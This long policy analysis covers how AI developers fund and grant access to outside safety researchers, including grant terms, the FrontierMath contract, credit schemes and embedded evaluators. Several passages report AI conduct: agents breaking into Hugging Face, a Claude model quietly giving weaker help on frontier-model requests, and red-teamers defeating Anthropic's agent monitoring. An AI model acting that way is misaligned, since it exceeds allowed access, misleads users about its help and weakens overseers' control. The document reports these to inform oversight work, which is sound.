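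Applicants for OpenAI's teen grants had less certainty about the terms. OpenAI reserved the right to require a grant agreement or other documents, and winners had to accept those terms to get the money. A researcher could spend weeks on a proposal without knowing who would own the data or whether any of it would be confidential. She could refuse the terms after winning, but by then she might have turned down other work.

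Unsuccessful applicants have little protection for their ideas. OpenAI told cybersecurity applicants not to send anything confidential, and applicants for Anthropic's science credits give up any claim over similar work that Anthropic has developed or commissioned. These clauses are understandable, since a company that reads hundreds of proposals will find some that resemble its existing projects. However, they would make it hard for a researcher to object if a funder rejected her method for detecting deception and then developed a very similar one.

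The agreement that sets a fellow's obligations may not be with the developer. In a 2025 advertisement, Anthropic told applicants that a "third-party talent partner" would employ them. Their duties on code and confidentiality could be in that partner's contract, a separate agreement with Anthropic, or both. OpenAI's fellowship announcement does not cover ownership or confidentiality either, and refers applicants to the application form for pay and eligibility details.

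OpenAI's and Anthropic's published terms make it easy to disclose the funding. OpenAI can use a cybersecurity grantee's name and project title in promotional material, and the grantee can tell people about the award. Anthropic's rights are much wider. It can advertise with the names, photographs and voices of the science researchers it funds, anywhere in the world and with no time limit. A developer could use such a clause to benefit from a respected scientist's reputation, even after the scientist had become a critic.

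### Overhead

Overhead, or indirect cost, is what a university charges a grant for buildings, administration and other shared services. If a project has $500,000 in direct costs, such as salaries and computing, a university that normally adds 50 percent would charge $250,000 in overhead. Under the cap on OpenAI's undated page, the university would receive only $50,000 in overhead and would have to find the other $200,000 itself or waive it.

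A low cap on overhead means more of the developer's money pays for research. It also favours universities rich enough to cover the remaining overhead themselves, and a researcher elsewhere may not get permission to apply.

OpenAI's rules on indirect costs vary by program. OpenAI (2025) let winners of its mental health grants charge reasonable indirect costs under their institutions' own policies, and its €500,000 *EMEA Youth and Wellbeing Grant* also covers reasonable indirect costs. This is easier for the university but leaves less for the project. With 50 percent overhead, the largest mental health grant, $100,000, would provide about $67,000 for research.

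### Renewal and termination

No funder promises a second grant in these documents. OpenAI told applicants that it might pay some multi-year grants annually, after a "lightweight review of progress". A researcher with a three-year grant of $900,000 might receive only $300,000 at first, and OpenAI could withhold the rest without having to reclaim any money. The review may well be a formality, but the page does not specify what would count as poor progress.

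The cybersecurity terms let OpenAI end a grantee's participation immediately if it exposes the company or anyone else to "risk of liability or harm". The clause is probably meant for grantees who break the law or release something dangerous. Read literally, it would also cover a grantee who found a flaw in an OpenAI product that might lead customers to sue. OpenAI can change the terms at any time by posting new ones on its website, and grantees are responsible for checking for changes.

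The rules of Anthropic's science programme let the company cancel or suspend it for any reason, and participants waive any claims over the cancellation. A researcher halfway through a study that needs $50,000 in credits could lose the rest without compensation. Safety researchers who plan a long study around free credits would face the same risk if their agreement has a similar clause.

### Criticism and work for competitors

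None of these documents forbids grantees from criticising the funder. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026) invited applicants to "develop, evaluate, or challenge" its own policy proposals. The cybersecurity terms come closest to a restriction on criticism, because they let grantees use OpenAI's name only to mention their award unless the company approves another use in writing. This rule is probably there to stop grantees from implying that OpenAI endorses their work, but a cautious university lawyer might still worry about a paper whose title criticises OpenAI by name.

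None of the documents bans work for a competitor either. Cybersecurity applicants had to disclose third-party funding for their projects, and applicants for the teen grants had to disclose industry funding and other conflicts of interest. Such disclosure is normal, and it benefits readers of the research if the information becomes public. But OpenAI also learns which applicants take money from its rivals, and could hold this against them without giving a reason. Recipients of credits or model access are also subject to the developer's terms of use, which contain further restrictions.

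### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath contract

FrontierMath shows how much a funder can control while leaving the recipient free to publish. Epoch AI built this set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems to test AI models. It measures ability rather than safety, though its results can also serve as a warning of rapid progress. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and OpenAI then paid for the main project.

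Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's contract with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to publicly reveal OpenAI's involvement.

Epoch asked for that permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI gave it only shortly before announcing its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI promoted o3 with a FrontierMath score of 25.2 percent, compared with a previous best of 2 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. On the same day, Epoch added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems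 and could see most of the answers.

#### What the contributors knew

More than 60 mathematicians helped write the FrontierMath problems. In a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one of Epoch's contractors complained that many of them had not known who was paying, even after the o3 announcement. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules against leaks, such as not discussing the problems by email. The contractor thought most of them believed only Epoch would have the questions and answers.

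Some contributors might have refused to take part if they had known. Several people who replied to the post argued that a developer could use the problems to make its models more capable, the opposite of what a contributor worried about AI might have wanted. Others thought the benchmark was still worthwhile because it informed the public about AI progress.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was involved, but not which one. Epoch later stated that the contract had never stopped it from telling every contributor that an AI company was involved. The contract can therefore explain why Epoch did not name OpenAI, but Epoch was responsible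 for leaving some contributors unaware that any AI company was paying.

#### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had the questions and solutions for all the problems except a "holdout set" of 50, which Epoch was still preparing in January 2025. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to train models on the material, but the agreement was only verbal.

Even a written promise not to train on the problems would not have stopped a developer from testing many versions of a model on FrontierMath and keeping the design choices that raised the score. Rivals without access to the problems could not do this. The final score would probably overstate the model's ability on new problems, even if the model had never trained on the answers.

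There is no proof that OpenAI did this. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, publicly denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. The AI sceptic Gary Marcus called on OpenAI to explain what access it had to the problems and whether it had trained on them, directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered a question from Fortune about o3's training when *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported the dispute.

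The holdout set was weaker than Epoch's first account suggested. Besiroglu had said that OpenAI had not seen it, but Epoch then explained that OpenAI would receive the 50 questions without the solutions. The economist Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that a proper test needs problems that nobody at OpenAI has seen. That would be safer, because a company with the questions can work out the answers or write similar problems for training, though withholding the solutions still makes cheating harder.

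#### What changed afterwards

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It has largely disclosed the FrontierMath arrangement. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch's results page for the hardest problems, includes a notice that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also lists its work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which is good evidence that developers do not always insist on exclusivity. The list does not give amounts and may leave out projects worth less than $30,000.

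Epoch also has better contract terms for a newer benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which is a collection of unsolved math problems that Epoch alone owns. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. Any developer can buy access to the verifiers, but as of July 2026 only OpenAI had done so, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

The original contract let Epoch publish a bad score for OpenAI's own model, so a reader who checked only for limits on publication would have found little wrong with it. The damaging clauses covered ownership and secrecy. A clause that hides the funder is unusually hard to detect because the recipient cannot explain what it is hiding. The details of this clause emerged because a contractor complained, and there is no way to count similar contracts that nobody complained about.

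### Influence that needs no clause

Epoch now has full control of Open Problems, but its only known customer for the verifiers is a company whose models it tests. OpenAI needs no contractual power over Epoch's results to have some influence, because Epoch knows that OpenAI can stop buying. (Epoch's large philanthropic grants make this much less of a threat than it would be to a small organisation.)

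Researchers who need a second grant are in a similar position. Tech Policy Press' *Beware of OpenAI's Grantwashing on AI Harms* argues that good research on mental health harms requires a sequence of studies with large samples. The median research project grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918 in 2024, more than six times the maximum OpenAI offered for a mental health project. A researcher who used OpenAI's money for a small first study could then need much more to find out whether the result was real. Because OpenAI is looking for ways to expand the programme, she would have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

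Suppose a researcher thinks she has a 50 percent chance of a second grant worth $200,000, and that publishing a harsh paper would cut that chance to 30 percent. The paper then has an expected cost to her of $40,000. She may be wrong about the developer, which might admire her honesty, but her belief is enough to make her soften the paper or choose a safer question next time.

The prospect of a job can affect a researcher's choice of project more than the terms of a grant or fellowship do, because a salary is worth more than most grants and lasts longer. More than a third of Anthropic's past fellows joined the company, and anyone who hopes to follow them has a reason to pick a project that a future manager cares about, even if the fellowship contract has no restrictions.

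Documents cannot show when funding leads researchers to censor themselves, because a researcher who drops an awkward question before writing a proposal leaves no record of it. She may not even know why she dropped it. Two professors could sign identical gift letters, yet one with tenure and other funders might write freely while the other avoided anything that could upset the developer. Publishing every agreement would reveal clauses like Epoch's, but not this self-censorship.

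## API credits and access to models

Because a developer can block research on its unreleased models whoever pays for it, the access it allows can matter more than its money.

### What each level of access makes possible

Most outside researchers have black-box access, which means they can send text to a model and see its answers. This is enough for many studies. For example, a researcher could show that a chatbot encourages users' delusions, but would have to examine the developer's training process to find out whether it had rewarded the model for agreeing with people.

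The table runs roughly from the most common kind of access to the rarest.

| Access | A safety question it makes answerable |
|---|---|
| Answers from a public model | Does the model encourage a user's false beliefs? |
| The model's full written reasoning | Does the model recognise a test before it behaves well? |
| Fine-tuning | Does extra training on one narrow task make the model behave badly in others? |
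| A version without safety training | What harm could the model do if its safeguards failed? |
| Weights | Do the model's internal workings reveal knowledge that its answers hide? |
| Training data and earlier versions | Did training reward the model for deceiving people? |
| Records of internal use, and interviews with staff | Has the model worked against its developer while doing the company's own tasks? |

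These levels don't always include the ones above them. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can examine and retrain it, but doesn't learn how its developer uses it. An evaluator inside a company may read records of internal use without seeing how the company designed the model.

Fine-tuning is especially useful for judging the worst a model could do. A model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge may lack the knowledge or may have it without showing it. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that researchers use further training to tell the two apart. It also wants to know whether fine-tuning with no harmful intent can weaken a model's safeguards. Researchers who could only send questions to a finished model would struggle to study either problem.

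In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical literature on testing and compared what auditors can learn with different levels of access. They concluded that auditors who can see a model's internal workings can test it more thoroughly and explain its faults better, and that documents about its development help them decide where to look. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have given a few organisations deeper access, but the credit schemes open to everyone else still cover only their standard public models.

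*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, examined which kinds of access different areas of research need and found that the public interfaces of the time lacked features that many studies depend on. It recommended special interfaces for researchers, which would allow deeper study while the weights stayed with the developer. Thinking Machines' Tinker service provides part of this by letting people fine-tune open-weight models remotely, but it doesn't help researchers study the internals of closed models such as Claude.

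Some questions concern the company as much as the model, and studying them can require access that API credits do not provide. In March 2026, METR reported on its *Updates* page that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

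### Credit schemes

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a standing programme that gives safety researchers free use of their public models. Both normally stop at $1,000.

| Programme | Amount | Who can apply | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 | People at universities, research organisations and research nonprofits | Public models only; credits expire after a year |
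| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | $1,000, rarely more | Researchers on safety topics that Anthropic considers a high priority | Standard models only; no fine-tuning |
| Thinking Machines Safety Research Grants | Up to $50,000 | People studying the safety of open-weight models | Credits for Tinker only |

OpenAI reviews applications every three months and especially wants researchers with little money to apply. Its topics range from misuse and fairness to interpretability, although someone who sees only a model's answers can study its internal workings only indirectly. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, successful applicants receive their credits about four to six weeks after the review. Someone who just misses one review could therefore wait more than four months. Researchers who change universities lose their remaining credits and have to apply again.

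Anthropic decides on applications to its External Researcher Access Program monthly. Competition looks severe, since Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) reports thousands of applications a month. The company may reject an application for any reason and does not explain its decisions. If it rejected a researcher whose topic threatens its interests, neither she nor other outsiders could tell whether the topic was the reason.

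If a short conversation with a model costs 10 cents, $1,000 in API credits buys 10,000 conversations, almost certainly enough to reveal a fault that appears once in every 1,000. If a long agent task costs $5, the same credits buy only 200 runs, with about an 18 percent chance of revealing a fault that occurs at the same rate. The dangerous faults that worry safety researchers may well be rare and confined to long tasks, so small grants are better suited to less worrying questions.

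Developers can evidently afford to give more. In 2025, Anthropic offered scientists up to $20,000 in credits, according to UBC's *Anthropic’s AI for Science Program Opens for Applications* (2025). That is 20 times its usual award for safety research of $1,000, an amount its own safety fellows can spend on computing in about two days. In July 2026, OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free use of its most advanced models through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). That programme is for science and mathematics. A safety researcher might use it to write code, but it isn't designed for running thousands of automated tests.

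Google has offered academics credits for its Gemini models and its cloud service, mainly through general research schemes in which safety proposals compete with proposals on other subjects. It also publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models, which are useful for interpretability research. However, a result from a small model may not hold for the largest ones.

### Usage rules and safe harbours

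A safety test can look exactly like an attempt to misuse a model. Someone who wants to measure how often a model agrees to help with a crime has to ask it for help with crimes, and the developer's filters may flag the account. Neither credit scheme solves this. Anthropic applies its usual penalties to grant recipients when their violations reach a set rate. OpenAI tells researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre.

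Anthropic has two other routes for researchers who want to test its safeguards. Those who already work closely with an employee can ask that person to seek an exemption for them, and those who study jailbreaks can apply to a bug bounty, which pays for reports of flaws. Granting exemptions through employees makes sense for security because the employee can vouch for the researcher, but it also makes permission easiest to get for people with connections at the company.

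In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies and found that rules against misuse could also deter honest testing. They proposed a legal safe harbour, in which a developer promises not to sue good-faith researchers, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. An independent body could support the technical safe harbour by approving researchers or hearing their appeals. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing promise to security researchers to cover some research on model safety. But appeals go to OpenAI's own help centre, which is a much weaker protection than the independent review that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

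A second paper by Longpre and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), dealt with what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. In it, experts in security, law and machine learning drew on how the software industry handles bugs to propose a standard report form, protection for people who file reports, and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. Anthropic's bounty covers part of this by rewarding reports of jailbreaks, but a bounty run by one company doesn't warn its rivals, even though the same flaw often affects several models.

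#### Losing access and losing a grant

A researcher who loses a developer's grant keeps the data she has collected and may be able to finish her study with other funding. If the developer suspends her account instead, she can't run the remaining tests, even if she can pay for them, and may also be unable to repeat an earlier test when a reviewer asks. An automated filter can suspend an account without anyone at the company having read the researcher's work. Researchers who have already downloaded an open-weight model don't face this risk, because the developer can't recall it.

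Developers can also end access by retiring a model. Anthropic lets researchers keep using certain retired models at the normal price, so they can check some older findings. Developers can refuse access before release too, even to a government. Anthropic kept a new Claude model out of the UK's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

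Hidden partial restrictions can damage research more than a suspension. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation disclosed that the model would detect requests related to building frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic apologised after an outcry and promised to make the restriction visible, according to a Wired report relayed by the programmer Willison (2026). A suspended researcher knows that her data are incomplete, but one who didn't know the model's answers were restricted could have published a serious underestimate of what it can do.

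### METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access close to that of its own staff. The six have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

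Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can tell the public whether it thinks a removal was justified. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for this work.

METR is the only evaluator at this level. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, is in the bottom one. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters does not report how many SecureBio staff are involved or who pays for them. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. Until then, a favourable review from SecureBio is weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked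 the publication of an unfavourable one.

The consultancy Accenture is also an evaluator, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic pays for its work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Accenture is probably large enough to meet that standard, but it still has a commercial interest in keeping Anthropic satisfied.

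For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But with this deeper access, it also reached a conclusion Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. It thought the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, a wider power than the one it described in October, perhaps because the review began under earlier terms. METR could still disclose whether a redaction mattered to its conclusions.

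Outside reviewers can also be useful with less access. For a 2025 review, METR had no team inside the company and worked from unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. After reviewing the February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In these cases, outside review seems to have improved the developer's reasoning as well as checked it.

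### Whether OpenAI matched the pledge

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". By late November, OpenAI had signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire but had not kept that promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

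| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly that of internal risk teams | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Agreed models, records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; number of people not stated | A handful of models, selected tests and records | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request redactions |

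The pilots are still worthwhile. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four subjects, including whether training encourages models to undermine the people who control them and whether models do so during internal use. Transluce will see models' unedited reasoning and takes no payment beyond computing, equipment and workspace. It must leave its results on internal-only models out of its public report, but a board committee at the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full findings and could act on a warning about such a model.

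OpenAI has more control over conversations with staff. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects against gossip and honest mistakes. It could also discourage an employee from reporting a problem that managers want kept quiet, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

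Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show, for instance, that engineers had doubts about a test that the official documents present as reliable.

Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope of METR's work at the company would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

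Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but concludes they fall short of Altman's pledge. He points out that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different promise, the White House accord on outside assessment it signed in September. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which would be the time to check the pledge again.

Outside researchers' access can also be limited by time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated on site. OpenAI first gave them two days, then extended this to six. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. With several more weeks, they could have read more of the material themselves.

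### The case for limits

Security is the developers' strongest argument for limiting access to unreleased models. Every organisation with access is another target for thieves, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than the developer. In 2026, for example, attackers stole one of METR's API keys for public models, and hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models then targeted METR in a sustained campaign. METR believes they reached no sensitive information (METR, 2026).

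The risk of theft is a good reason to keep weights on the developer's premises, but a much weaker reason to exclude a vetted evaluator who works there on a company laptop. Evaluators can also limit what their own colleagues know. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

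Misuse is a stronger argument against broad exemptions from usage rules. A criminal could claim to be a researcher, and a developer that receives thousands of applications a month can't investigate each one closely. An independent body that checks researchers' identities would reduce this problem, but it would have to refuse some honest people with unusual backgrounds.

Privacy justifies restricting outside researchers' access to customers' conversations, since customers often don't expect a stranger to read what they write. But those conversations contain some of the most important evidence of harm to users. A developer could run a researcher's analysis on its own computers and release only the totals, which would protect customers better than sharing the text. The researcher would still have to trust that the developer had used complete data.

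Anthropic treats the design of its models as a trade secret and withholds it from evaluators, partly because they may also work for other companies. That concern is reasonable, but a person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that the same information can be relevant to a model's risks. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic later became more flexible.

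Some of the researchers' requests would reveal almost nothing of value to a rival or a thief. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly and be open about limits on access. Private interviews carry some risk of a leak, but there is very little risk in publishing a list of what an evaluator asked for and did not get. Transluce plans to publish such a list at the end of its six weeks at OpenAI.

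## Whether calls for proposals change what researchers study

A call for proposals, a funder's published invitation to apply for money, could influence researchers while they are still choosing a question. A developer that refuses access to a model can stop a study only later, when someone already wants to do it.

### How a list of topics could steer a field

Suppose a computer scientist plans to study how AI companies decide that a model is safe enough to release. In November 2024 she reads a call for proposals from the AI Safety Fund, which four developers helped finance. The *RFP* (2024) offers $350,000 to $600,000 for projects on AI and cybersecurity. It suggests testing whether frontier models can exploit new software flaws, and measuring how much AI helps people attack or defend computer systems. She has the skills, so she puts the release study aside and proposes a cybersecurity benchmark.

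The fund's reviewers would look at how directly her project applies to frontier models and whether anyone could put the results into practice. A benchmark should do well on both criteria. The fund told applicants that critical views of its donors would not rule out an award, so she could have criticized OpenAI freely, but a study of release decisions would still not have fit a call for proposals on cybersecurity.

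If a researcher wins a grant to build cyber tests, she hires two doctoral students, who spend a year learning to build them. They become experts in testing models but know little about how companies make decisions. Their papers help them win the next grant, because the funder also considers applicants' track records. Other funders read the papers and cite them in their own calls, which draws more people to the topic.

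Thinking Machines Lab's August 2026 call for proposals cites more than a dozen papers under its topics, including research by Anthropic on filtering dangerous material out of training data. Citing earlier work is normal scholarship, and a call that ignored it would be worse, but the practice gives an advantage to subjects that already have papers.

Much less is known about student training. *The 'snowball effect'*, an article on early-career funding from the alcohol industry, notes that there is little research on how scientists decide whether to seek industry money.

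Funders can also shape a proposal while the applicant is writing it, as the Alignment Project's experts could when they helped shortlisted applicants. The project's criteria may also have shaped proposals. UK AISI's *How to apply* says applicants should consider how their research fits "industry or regulatory needs". This wording favours work that companies or regulators can use. It doesn't necessarily favour companies, because a regulator may need a result that industry would rather not have.

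Time limits may matter as much as topics. The AI Safety Fund's cybersecurity projects were limited to one year, and OpenAI's safety fellowship lasts under five months. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered American academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms and asked how each would affect their research. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, and longer or larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. A funder that pays for only a year is therefore likely to get less risky and quicker projects, whatever topics it lists.

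### What five calls ask for

The table shows which subjects five funders named in their calls. "No" means that the funder didn't name the subject, not that it refused to fund it. The AI Safety Fund's column covers only its cybersecurity call.

| Subject | Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | AI Safety Fund (2024) | Alignment Project (2025) | OpenAI Safety Fellowship (2026) | Thinking Machines (2026) |
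|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight of models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse by people | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Conduct of AI companies | No | No | No | No | No |
| Whether to slow AI development | No | No | No | No | No |
| Labour and the distribution of power | No | No | No | No | No |

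Evaluation is the only subject on all five lists. The AI Safety Fund also favoured it in its other calls in the same round. In one, the fund sought tests of AI agents and ways to verify an agent's identity, according to the grants website fundsforNGOs. Interpretability is less common than its prominence in the field might suggest.

All five funders left room for other ideas. UK AISI, for example, invited proposals on problems it had not listed, but only within alignment and control. A new mathematical approach would therefore be eligible, but a history of how OpenAI made its safety decisions almost certainly would not. OpenAI named ethics as a priority for its fellowship but gave no examples. That priority might cover some questions about power.

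A technical call can reasonably leave these subjects out. Thinking Machines is giving away credits for training models, which wouldn't help someone who wants to interview former employees. Machine learning experts would be poor judges of a labour economics proposal, and Anthropic and OpenAI both fund research on jobs through separate programmes. Few readers would trust a study of OpenAI's conduct that OpenAI had paid for. Leaving a subject out does harm only if nobody else funds it, and philanthropists and governments have enough money to do so.

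The AI Safety Fund's awards closely match what it asked for. Judging by the titles the Frontier Model Forum published, seven of the 11 projects in the second round measure what models can do or how much harm they could cause. Two are about monitoring or overseeing AI agents. The other two are about detecting biological threats and how AI agents in a group sanction one another.

This match doesn't show that the calls changed anyone's plans. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, two of the 11 winners, had already used first-round money from the fund to build tests of dangerous abilities, and they would probably have wanted to build more anyway.

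### How much it costs to move a scientist

The best estimate of how much funding changes what scientists study comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which lets scientists propose their own projects but also issues calls on particular subjects. A typical call sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

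Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, measured how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to each call. He counted the terms they shared and gave more weight to rare ones, the same method that PubMed, a database of medical research, uses to find related articles. Among about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, the scientist applied in only about one in 1,800.

He then estimated how the chance of applying rose with the money on offer and with the scientist's similarity to the call. A bigger pot also attracts more rivals, which makes it less appealing, so he estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect and held that number constant. The quantity of interest is a ratio:

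*power of money to redirect = effect of more money on applying ÷ effect of more similarity on applying*

Getting a scientist to move one standard deviation further from her past work took roughly a fourfold increase in expected funding. Myers put this at an extra $1 million a year in the 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

One standard deviation is a small change in topic. In the online appendix, Myers gives the example of a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be an unusually close next project, while a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average in distance. Most outsiders would call both projects monkey vaccine research, but the team would want about four times as much expected funding to choose the HIV relative over dengue.

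Scientists would expect roughly $4 million for a larger change, of 30 percent, according to Myers's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019). Changes of this size are common in the data, so scientists do move to new topics, but it is expensive to get them to move to a topic someone else chooses. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) also concludes from Myers's results that similarity to past work matters much more than money in the decision to apply.

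Myers also tested whether winning a grant changes what scientists later publish. To separate the effect of the money from the quality of the proposals, he compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years.

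If AI researchers behaved like these biomedical scientists, very few would change topics in response to developers' calls. The average Superalignment Fast Grant was about $200,000, a twentieth of the $4 million, and Thinking Machines offers at most $50,000 in credits. The calls would mostly fund people who already worked close to the listed topics. This would select researchers rather than change what they study, though it could still shift the field toward those topics.

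AI researchers would probably change topics for less money, though. A biomedical laboratory may own a piece of equipment worth over $100,000 that is useless for another topic, whereas a machine learning group can keep using its computers and much of its code. Students have little earlier work to abandon, and a year's support from the Fast Grants could easily decide the subject of a thesis. Myers's figures are therefore better evidence about established professors than about the people most likely to take a fellowship.

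Some researchers who appear to have changed topics may also have changed only how they describe their work. A researcher who studies errors in image classifiers can call the same project "adversarial robustness" when a safety funder asks for work on that topic. Myers's measure relies on the words in publications and applications, so a similar study of AI would need people to read the papers and judge whether the research had changed.

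### What reviews of industry funding found

Health researchers have studied corporate influence on research agendas for much longer than AI researchers have. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, searched three databases for studies of this influence in any field. They found 36 articles, according to the University of Sydney (2018), where the lead author worked. In 19 of these, industry tended to favour research on products, processes or activities that companies could sell. The team concluded that corporate interests can drive research away from the questions that matter most for public health.

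The 19 articles are just over half of the total, but this doesn't mean that industry redirected half of all research. Fabbri and colleagues did a scoping review, which maps the existing studies of a subject without combining them to estimate the size of an effect. Their review supports the claim that companies influence research agendas in several industries, but it can't be used to estimate how large the influence would be in AI.

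In a related study of projects sponsored by the food industry, about 40 percent dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity, and 10 percent with highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Exercise is worth studying, but this emphasis is convenient for the sponsors. The worry is that the public hears much more about exercise than about the sponsors' products, even if every study is accurate.

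These figures describe what companies paid for, but many of the scientists may have studied exercise before any food company approached them. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* cites some studies that found working with industry skewed academic agendas and others that found no significant skew. It also warns against relying on surveys and interviews, because scientists may not notice outside influences on their choice of subject.

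The comparison with AI is imperfect. A food company that funds research on exercise draws attention away from its product, whereas the five AI calls, all of which had developers' support, ask researchers to look for faults in the product, AI models. A closer parallel would be a food company that pays for tests of its ingredients but not for research on its marketing.

### The case of weak-to-strong generalisation

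Weak-to-strong generalisation is the best topic for testing whether calls for proposals steer AI research, because OpenAI put it first on its list of topics for the Fast Grants. Researchers had long studied how to train models on unreliable labels. OpenAI used a small model to supervise a much larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI.

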